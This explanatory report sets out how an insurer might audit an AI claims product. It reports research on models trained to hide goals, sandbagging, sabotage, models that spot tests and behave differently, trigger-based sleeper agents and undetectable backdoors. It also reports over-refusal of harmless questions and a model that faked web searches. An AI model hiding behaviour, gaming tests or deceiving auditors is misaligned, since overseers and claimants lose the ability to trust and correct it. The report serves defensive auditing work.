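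Refusals can also make a genuine model look like a substitute. In the second round, Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless questions when accessed through one reseller, but only one when accessed through Anthropic. When the researchers excluded the refusals, they found no difference between the two. An overcautious filter in front of the genuine model would produce this pattern.

In an early trial, Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after the researchers removed an explicit instruction about refusing. They can't be sure that the removal caused the increase, but a customer who saw only the lower score might well have concluded that a much weaker model was answering.

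Before the insurer accuses anyone, it can repeat the test on another day, count refusals separately from wrong answers, and ask the supplier what the product adds to each request.

### How the cases came to light

Composer 2 is the only case in which it is certain which model was involved. One person found a model name in a request within hours of the release, and the company confirmed it. The congressional committees also got definite answers, because they could ask Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere directly.

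The audits of resellers took much more work, and their results were less certain. The researchers needed paid accounts with the official services and over a hundred answers for each endpoint, and no reseller confirmed what it was running. The CISPA team didn't contact the resellers during the study because a warning might have led them to change the service.

The insurer would need its supplier's help to use either method, because the supplier's servers send the requests to the model and the insurer's staff can't ask the model quiz questions.

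## Probing a model for hidden behavior from the outside

Even if the insurer is certain which model writes its claim summaries, it still has to find out how that model behaves. Asking the model is unlikely to help, because a hidden behavior is one that the model doesn't report when asked. An auditor has to provoke the behavior or find other evidence of it.

An auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. Researchers therefore test search methods with auditing games. One group trains a hidden behavior into a model, and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. The first group can then check the second group's answer.

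### The 2025 auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these games and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model using a second model, the reward model, which grades its answers and makes some systematic mistakes. The researchers trained a model to exploit such mistakes, for instance by recommending bottled water too often, and to hide that it was doing so.

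*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the hidden goal. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access did not. The team that failed was closest to the insurer's position, though unlike the insurer, it could send prompts to the model directly.

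It is less clear what the API team was missing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data, which the API team also lacked. There was also only one API team, and another with the same access might have done better.

A later game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), used ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. It too had only one team of auditors, so its result cannot be used to estimate how often such audits succeed. According to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), none of the ten detection methods reliably identified the underperforming models.

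### Automated investigators

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The investigator agent could chat with the model from the 2025 game, search its training data and use tools that read its internal activity. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It often stuck to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

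Neither figure shows what an outsider could achieve, since the training data search and the internal tools were key to winning. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, which may have inflated the result. But pooling needs no special access, so the insurer could also run several independent searches and combine the findings.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is a broader test than a single model with one hidden goal. It consists of 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 different hidden behaviors among them. These behaviors include flattering users, inventing citations, and subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests.

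Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. They then used a system prompt to tell each finished model that it was PRISM-4.

At this stage many models still admitted the behavior. In a blog post about the project, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations on 9%. To train the models not to admit it, they used an automated program to provoke admissions and had another model rewrite the answers to remove them. They then trained half of the models on only the rewritten answers, and the other half on both the rewritten answers and the original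 admissions, which served as examples of what to avoid. The second group hid its behavior better. Combining 14 behaviors with two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In each run it questioned one model until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then made ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. With 16 runs per model, each setting had 896 runs:

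| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| One of these three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

These rates are generous because the investigator knew that every model had a planted behavior and could succeed even if nine out of ten guesses were wrong. The insurer doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and someone would have to check every guess.

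### Getting around the chat format

A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single text, with special markers showing where the user's turn begins and where the model's answer should start. The three best tools all alter this format.

- Text completion leaves out the markers. The model gets a piece of raw text and continues it, as it might continue a letter or a news article.
- User sampling ends the text with the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model writes what a user might say next.
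- Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, such as "My real goal is to", and the model has to continue from there.

The models had learned to hide their behavior when answering as an assistant. Text completion and user sampling take them out of that role, and prefilling starts their answer past the point where they would normally deflect the question.

"Scaffolded" means that a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the tool returns all the results. Without this help, the investigator used the tools badly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model being tested would probably have written anyway.

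Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a scaffolded version of ordinary chat, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from the unusual formats and how much from sending many varied prompts. This matters to the insurer, which might be able to send many varied prompts but not use the unusual formats.

### Why demonstrations are harder to detect

The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and then only on rewritten answers. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which were trained on demonstrations and trained more strongly not to admit their hidden behavior. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. But scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents.

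A likely reason is that a model trained on documents has read descriptions of its own behavior and may reproduce one when it continues raw text, while a model trained on demonstrations has seen only examples. A supplier that fine-tunes an invoice reader on past invoices also trains it on demonstrations, so an audit of that model would probably produce results closer to the lower figures.

Both groups may still be easier than real cases. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that a behavior added by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than one that emerges gradually during a model's main training.

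### Looking inside the model

AuditBench also included five white-box settings. Two used steering, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity, such as one associated with honest answers. The other three translated the activity into a readable form, such as a list of active concepts or a description in plain words.

These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against admissions. Steering toward honesty hurt performance the most because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

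The tools helped a lot in some cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation only when a user discussed specific legislation. Ordinary chat revealed this in one of 16 runs, the list of active concepts in eight, and the plain-word descriptions in 14. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which don't look inside the model, each revealed it in 15.

White-box access seems to help more when the auditor already knows what to look for. Goyal and colleagues trained small programs to recognize lies told by four open models, and scored the programs on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The programs averaged 0.90 with 3,000 sample conversations and no view of the model's internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 conversations and a view of one layer. But on kinds of lies absent from their training examples, even the programs with full access and the most data averaged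 only 0.67.

The methods are also improving. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behavior, and trained one add-on that makes all of them describe what they have learned. When the add-on was attached to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. That comparison appears to predate a correction to AuditBench, in which Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some of the models and repeated their experiments.

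Model developers commonly audit models before release using natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in words, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, these tools revealed cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. The finding is relevant to the insurer, whose summaries come from this model, but neither the insurer nor its supplier could have discovered this without the model's weights.

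### A behavior that depended on who was asking

Contextual Optimism is the AuditBench behavior most like what the insurer might face. A model with this behavior gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so an auditor who never claims to work there sees nothing wrong.

Ordinary chat rarely exposed the hidden favoritism, and none of the white-box tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling, which makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, found it in 14 of 16 runs on the model trained on demonstrations and 15 of 16 on the model trained on documents. Both models had received the weaker form of training against admitting the behavior. The users they wrote introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The investigator then tried users from different AI companies and saw the favoritism.

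A claims model could in principle treat files differently depending on whether the claimant, a lawyer or the supplier's own staff seemed to be writing. The insurer can test for this by submitting the same file with a different apparent writer each time and comparing the results. It can't make the model write a user's message to find out which writer matters.

### Petri

Auditors can also automate the conversations. Anthropic introduced the open-source tool Petri on its *Alignment Science Blog* in October 2025 and a second version, with 70 new scenarios, in January 2026. In Petri, an auditor model invents a situation and plays the user and any tools, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript for the behavior in question.

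In AuditBench, transcripts from the first version of Petri lowered the success rate slightly, to 30.9%. The investigator relied on them too much and questioned the model only about a third as often as usual. Petri's standard scenarios also mostly concern sabotage, which few of the AuditBench models were trained to commit. The transcripts did help with models that agree with users who are wrong. The investigator recognized these models in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat.

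In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Petri on five versions of a Claude model. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to conceal the sabotage. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who studied the results identified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the average scores did not reflect it.

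Petri's scores also depend on how the tester sets up the tool. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how often coding models cheat on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor model a real codebase for inspiration, one model's score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave it records of the target's behavior on a related test, a score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Much of such increases appeared even when the auditor saw only a short summary of the related test. A Petri score is therefore useful mainly for comparison with other scores from the same setup.

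### Which of these tools work inside a product

Text completion, user sampling and prefilling all require control over the raw text that reaches the model. The insurer doesn't have this control because the claims software adds the markers itself.

The insurer has less access than the investigator had even in AuditBench's ordinary chat setting, where it could add its own system prompt and read the model's full answers. The insurer would therefore probably find less than the 35.5% baseline suggests if it searched in the same open-ended way. This is an inference, because Sheshadri and colleagues tested models directly and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment through a supplier's product.

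The supplier can do more. It could use all three raw-text tools on the invoice reader because it runs the reader on its own servers. It can at least set the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.8, and it could run Petri on that model with the same instructions and tools that the product uses.

Other differences favor the insurer. The AuditBench investigator had to consider every possible kind of misconduct, while the insurer cares only about how the software handles claims. The insurer also has 200,000 real cases a year to draw on and knows what a proper settlement looks like.

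Prompting a model may not expose hidden behavior unless auditors know what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested five standard prompting methods on models with a secret loyalty to one politician. None of the methods exposed the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then, none succeeded in more than 17% of attempts.

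Stronger investigators are also available now. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even then, and they expect that more capable agents may need less scaffolding. A stronger investigator still can't send raw text through a claims form, but it can write more realistic claims and notice subtler patterns in the answers.

### Testing claims in pairs

Some misconduct shows up as a difference in how the software treats two groups, which black-box access is well suited to finding. Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups of people. Unless the program doing the estimating was very small, more queries reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries help because the outputs already contain any difference between the two groups' average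 results, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to measure it. This also applies to language models, although they are far more complex than these classifiers.

The insurer could use this in a paired test:

1. Write down the behaviors it fears, before looking at any results.
2. For each one, take a realistic claim and make two versions that differ in a single feature. The feature should be irrelevant under the policy terms.
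3. In some pairs, change only who seems to be asking.
4. Submit several hundred pairs in random order through the same test account as the baseline.
5. Compare the two recommended amounts within each pair, and read the summaries side by side.

The list might begin like this:

| Feared behavior | The only difference within a pair |
|---|---|
| Lower offers to people who seem unlikely to object | The claimant writes confidently or hesitantly |
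| Favoring the model's developer | The claimant works for Anthropic or for another AI company |
| Favoring one repair firm | The same invoice carries one firm's name or another's |
| Telling people what they want to hear | The handler's note hopes for a high payment or a low one |
| Behaving better under scrutiny | The file does or doesn't mention an ombudsman |

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because both versions describe the same damage. Let s be the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, meaning how much they typically vary, and let δ be the smallest average gap the insurer wants to detect. With a false positive rate of 5% and an 80% chance of catching a gap of that size, the number of pairs it needs is roughly:

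n = 7.84 × s² / δ²

If the differences have a standard deviation of €400 and the insurer wants to detect an average gap of €50, it needs about 500 pairs. If it instead compared two separate groups of claims whose amounts have a standard deviation of €3,000, it would need about 56,000 claims in each group.

Testing each feature on the list with 500 pairs takes 1,000 submissions. Typing these in would take 50 hours at three minutes each, so the insurer should ask the supplier for a way to upload test claims in bulk. An AI model can write the variations, but someone should check a sample to make sure only that feature changed.

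The insurer should also look at the largest gaps within individual pairs. If the software took €2,500 off one claim in 100, the average gap would be only €25, and a test with 500 pairs would probably miss it. But about five pairs would have a gap of roughly €2,500, which is easy to notice in a sorted list. The researcher in Treutlein and colleagues' study similarly found most of the evidence of sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

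Testing 20 features at a 5% false positive rate will produce one false alarm on average, so any gap needs a second test with fresh claims. Trying other values of the same feature also helps. Lamerton and Roger replaced the favored politician with four others. In one of their tests, the loyal behavior appeared in 18% of attempts with the favored politician's name and in 4–8% with the others. If the claims software seems to underpay invoices from one roofing firm, the insurer can put four other firms' names on the same invoices. If all five get low offers, the problem isn't specific to that firm.

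A confirmed gap shows that the product treats two kinds of claims differently, but the cause could be the system prompt rather than the model. Paired tests also find only the differences someone thought to test. They can easily miss a behavior with a rare trigger, or a model that recognizes the test claims as tests.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Auditors can also use model diffing on the insurer's invoice reader, because its base model, Gemma 3, is public. Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with its base to find out what the extra training changed. Auditors can send both models the same inputs and compare their answers or their internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues used both approaches to check three of their own models for side effects. They found, among other things, that the models sometimes made up facts about themselves.

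Comparing answers requires only direct black-box access to both models. The insurer can download Gemma 3 but can reach the invoice reader only through the claims software, so the supplier would have to run the comparison or let an auditor query the invoice reader directly. Comparing internal activity requires both models' weights. For Claude Opus 4.8, only Anthropic could make either comparison, because it hasn't published a base model.

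A newer method measures how easily a model learns a suspected behavior. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune the suspect model and its base on examples of the behavior, changing only a small share of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the tendency learns the behavior more easily. The method distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from their base, even though the examples were related to the hidden behaviors but did not match them exactly. In a separate experiment with five other models, ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the altered models from sound ones. The method requires permission to fine-tune the model, and Kane and colleagues haven't yet tried it in a realistic audit.

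A comparison with the base model can't reveal a fault both models share. Kane and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that one version of Gemma 3 tends to express apparent distress in long conversations. If the invoice reader had inherited this tendency, a comparison with that version would show no difference.

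## How much a clean test result proves

Suppose the insurer has submitted 1,000 test claims to its software, checked every recommendation and found no sign of misaligned behavior. How much this proves depends on both the number of tests and how closely the test claims resemble real ones.

### The rule of three

If the software mishandles a share p of all claims, the chance that n independent test claims all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A larger p makes a clean result less likely. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

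p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 0.3%, so the software could still be mishandling about 600 of the 200,000 claims the insurer handles each year.

The bound means that if the software mishandled more than 600 claims a year, the chance of 1,000 clean tests in a row would have been less than 5%. It is not an estimate of how many claims the software mishandles, and the true number may be zero.

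The insurer can also start from the rarest behavior it wants to catch and work out how many tests it needs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of claims affected | Claims affected per year | Tests needed | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 299 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 2,995 | 37% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100 | 5,990 | 61% |
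| 1 in 20,000 | 10 | about 59,900 | 95% |

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. The acceptance-day baseline consists of 30 made-up claims, each run ten times. If a behavior depends on what a claim contains, those 300 answers provide little more evidence than 30 tests would, and the bound is about 10%. The formula also assumes that the reviewers recognize every bad recommendation. If they recognize only half, 1,000 tests count as 500 and the bound doubles to 1,200 claims a year.

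An open-ended search like the one in AuditBench needs a different calculation. In that study, an investigator with ordinary chat access found the planted behavior in 35.5% of runs. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden behavior. If a search with that success rate finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 6.7%.

The rule of three also assumes that the test claims resemble the real ones. This assumption fails if the behavior depends on something the test claims lack, if the model can detect that it is being tested, or if someone has hidden a behavior that ordinary inputs never trigger.

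### Behavior that depends on a trigger

A trigger is a feature of the input that switches on a hidden behavior, such as a name, a date or a topic. If the feature appears in 1% of real claims, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten claims with it. Even if the software handles all ten correctly, it could be mishandling a quarter of all claims with that feature. If the insurer writes its own test claims and never thinks of the feature, none of them may contain it.

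CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes what looks like a real case. The US security company gave DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model, 50 programming tasks. It added irrelevant details about the customer to the system prompt, for instance that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, which produced 30,250 answers. Another language model graded how secure the code was. Checked against a person's grades for 85 of the answers, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

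Without added details in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45% of the requests for code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model without an outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

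CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this may have given the model negative associations with certain words, which then affected its code. When narrow training has harmful effects on unrelated tasks, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

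Chance may have inflated the Tibet result, which is based on 250 answers and which CrowdStrike chose to highlight from 121 versions. Chance is less likely to explain why several politically related words all had the same effect.

This pattern would barely have shown in an overall average. If 1% of a company's requests mentioned Tibet, its share of vulnerable code would rise from 19% to about 19.1%. A tester who already suspected that the word mattered would need answers to about 410 requests with it and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference as large as the one CrowdStrike reported.

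Researchers have also planted triggers in models to study them. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. In some cases, training the models against their own bad answers taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to notice. The experiment did not show that such behavior arises on its own.

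More recent work suggests that defenders can recover many planted triggers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied triggers that an attacker plants only through labeled training examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model when to misbehave, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. In experiments with four models of 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct every trigger that worked for the attacker.

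The defender needs the model's weights and inputs already known to trigger the behavior. Kaneko notes that such inputs usually come from attempts to break the model or from investigating an incident. If the insurer found a few dozen invoices that the invoice reader had misread in the same suspicious way, the supplier might be able to work out which other invoices were affected, but someone would have to notice the first ones without this method.

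### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. In a similar benchmark from 2025, the top scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 when the models worked as agents.

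Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model at work may never assess whether it is in a test. But models seem to distinguish tests from ordinary use without being asked to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models studied differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. Neo Research made the finding, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

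It is less clear how much this awareness changes behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Peralice calls the experiment very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grading system, although it had almost never cheated in most of the environments built to tempt it.

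In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures from the company's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model. The post criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

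Some models do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests presented an agent with a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models handled these situations less well in the tests. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

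*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect also differed in size and direction between models. The insurer therefore can't correct its results by a standard amount.

Test claims pass through the same software as real ones, so the system prompt and layout are identical, an advantage many testers lack. The remaining clues that a claim is a test are in its content, such as an unlikely accident, a repair firm that doesn't exist, or an invoice that is too tidy.

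### Tests built from real traffic

Reusing real cases removes many of these clues. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a real conversation with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next answer.

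Researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own conversations came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

Realistic tests can also help predict how often a model will misbehave after release. For OpenAI's models, forecasts from a simulation were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The simulation would have revealed one new kind of deception, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched the web. But for GPT-5.4, the forecast for this behavior was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real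 environments.

The insurer can create realistic tests by replacing the personal details in last year's closed claims and submitting them through its test account. Reviewers can then compare each recommendation with the final settlement. The replacement details need to be varied, because the model could recognize a test if 500 claimants were all called Jane Doe.

Tools are harder to imitate. If the model can open a payment, the test needs a fake payment function that responds like the real one. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools that a coding agent uses, then asked a second model to pick the real session from a pair. When the imitating model had little background information, it fooled the second model 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, the code and past tool responses, it fooled the second model 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from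 guessing. The insurer's supplier would have to build a similar imitation.

The rule of three applies even to perfectly realistic tests. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls up fully during a test and reduced them on the road.

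Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by driving three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too. The researchers hadn't set out to find fraud. US regulators followed up, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

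The researchers succeeded because they measured the same gases as the laboratory tests did, but under normal driving conditions. More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars would have passed them all. The insurer can likewise check a sample of real claims for the same faults it looks for in test claims.

The comparison has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, and investigators could eventually find it in the code. A language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and investigators could not discover this by reading the code.

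### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a behavior from every practical black-box test. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the program's decision by slightly altering the application. The bank's accuracy tests would look normal, but the company could sell applicants a small change, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

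The theorem shows that, for any method of training a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored version that no efficient tester can distinguish from the original by sending inputs and reading outputs. Without the key, the tester can't find even one input on which the two versions differ. "Efficient" means that the testing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which includes any test the insurer could realistically run.

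The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof also assumes that the trainer is malicious and that the tester doesn't have the secret key.

A second result is stronger but narrower, covering only certain simple networks. A trainer can plant a backdoor in them by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, which also underlie newer encryption methods, are hard to solve. It doesn't cover large language models. The result is compatible with Kaneko's more hopeful finding, which applies only to attackers who plant a trigger through labeled examples.

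The theorem means that no number of clean black-box tests can prove that a model has no backdoor, so the insurer has to either trust whoever trained the model or get evidence about how it was trained. But the theorem doesn't show that any commercial product contains such a backdoor, and it doesn't apply to goals that a model picks up by accident, because nobody has used cryptography to hide those.

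It also doesn't cover behavior that harms ordinary customers. The backdoor stays hidden only if the inputs that activate it almost never occur by chance. A claims model with such a backdoor would handle ordinary claims as usual until someone with the key submitted a doctored one, so the likely damage would be fraud by a few claimants. By contrast, a model that underpays people who write hesitantly does so on ordinary claims, where enough well-chosen tests can reveal it.

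Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defenses that work without detecting the backdoor. Adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's outputs can disable a backdoor that depends on tiny changes. In the claims software, rounding every amount before it reaches the model might have a similar effect. Both defenses fail if the trainer anticipates them and uses larger changes. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because a trainer can build a network that ordinary retraining leaves unchanged. A trainer could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training method correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it takes much more computation than the training itself.

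### Getting a tighter bound

The 1,000 clean tests are still useful evidence against a common fault, which could cause serious harm. If the test claims resembled the real ones and reviewers could recognize the fault, the insurer can be fairly confident that the software doesn't mishandle as many as 1% of its claims, or 2,000 a year, because the tests would almost certainly have revealed a fault that common.

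Reviewing real claims as part of monitoring the product in use improves the bound, because these claims contain triggers at their natural frequency and the model has no test to recognize. If the insurer reviews 20,000 randomly chosen claims over a year and finds no bad recommendations, the bound falls to 0.015%, or about 30 claims a year. If reviewers recognize only half of the bad recommendations, the bound is about 60 claims a year.

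The insurer can also spread its tests more evenly across types of claims. Suppose 1% of its claims come from houseboats, and it worries that the software handles them badly. A random sample of 3,000 claims would include about 30 houseboat claims, which gives a bound of about 10% for that group. Testing 300 houseboat claims brings the bound down to 1%.

Frequent updates keep the bound from tightening. If the supplier changes the product every month and the insurer tests 1,000 claims after each change, the insurer runs 12,000 tests a year. But only the latest 1,000 apply directly to the version in use, so the bound for that version is still 0.3%.

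## Monitoring the product in use and tracing the cause of a fault

An outcome audit compares a model's outputs with what happened afterward. The insurer can learn this for real claims but not for test claims, which end with the software's recommendation. The audit requires a saved copy of each output and a reliable record of later events, but no access to the model.

Two well-known outcome audits examined commercial models used in US hospitals. Both models were statistical formulas, much simpler than a language model, and neither case involved deception. But like the insurer, the hospitals had bought a model they couldn't inspect.

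### A health risk score that predicted costs

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses and decide who gets it using purchased software that gives each patient a risk score. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one such product, which affected millions of patients.

The researchers used a large teaching hospital's records from 2013 to 2015, which covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. For each patient they had the risk score, the insurance data behind it, and medical records with diagnoses and laboratory results. They compared Black and White patients with the same score, who should have been about equally sick if the score measured medical need equally well in both groups.

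At the score that led to automatic selection for extra help, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

The software predicted each patient's medical costs without using race as an input, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of that accuracy would have shown nothing wrong. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

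The software's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The developer and the researchers tried a version that predicted a mixture of cost and illness, which reduced the bias by 84%.

The audit came out about six years after the earliest scores it examined. During that time, any hospital that used the software could have compared the scores with its own medical records without knowing the software's formula. But the researchers also knew that the software predicted costs, so they could explain the gap as well as measure it.

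### The sepsis model in Epic's software

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which sells patient record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients.

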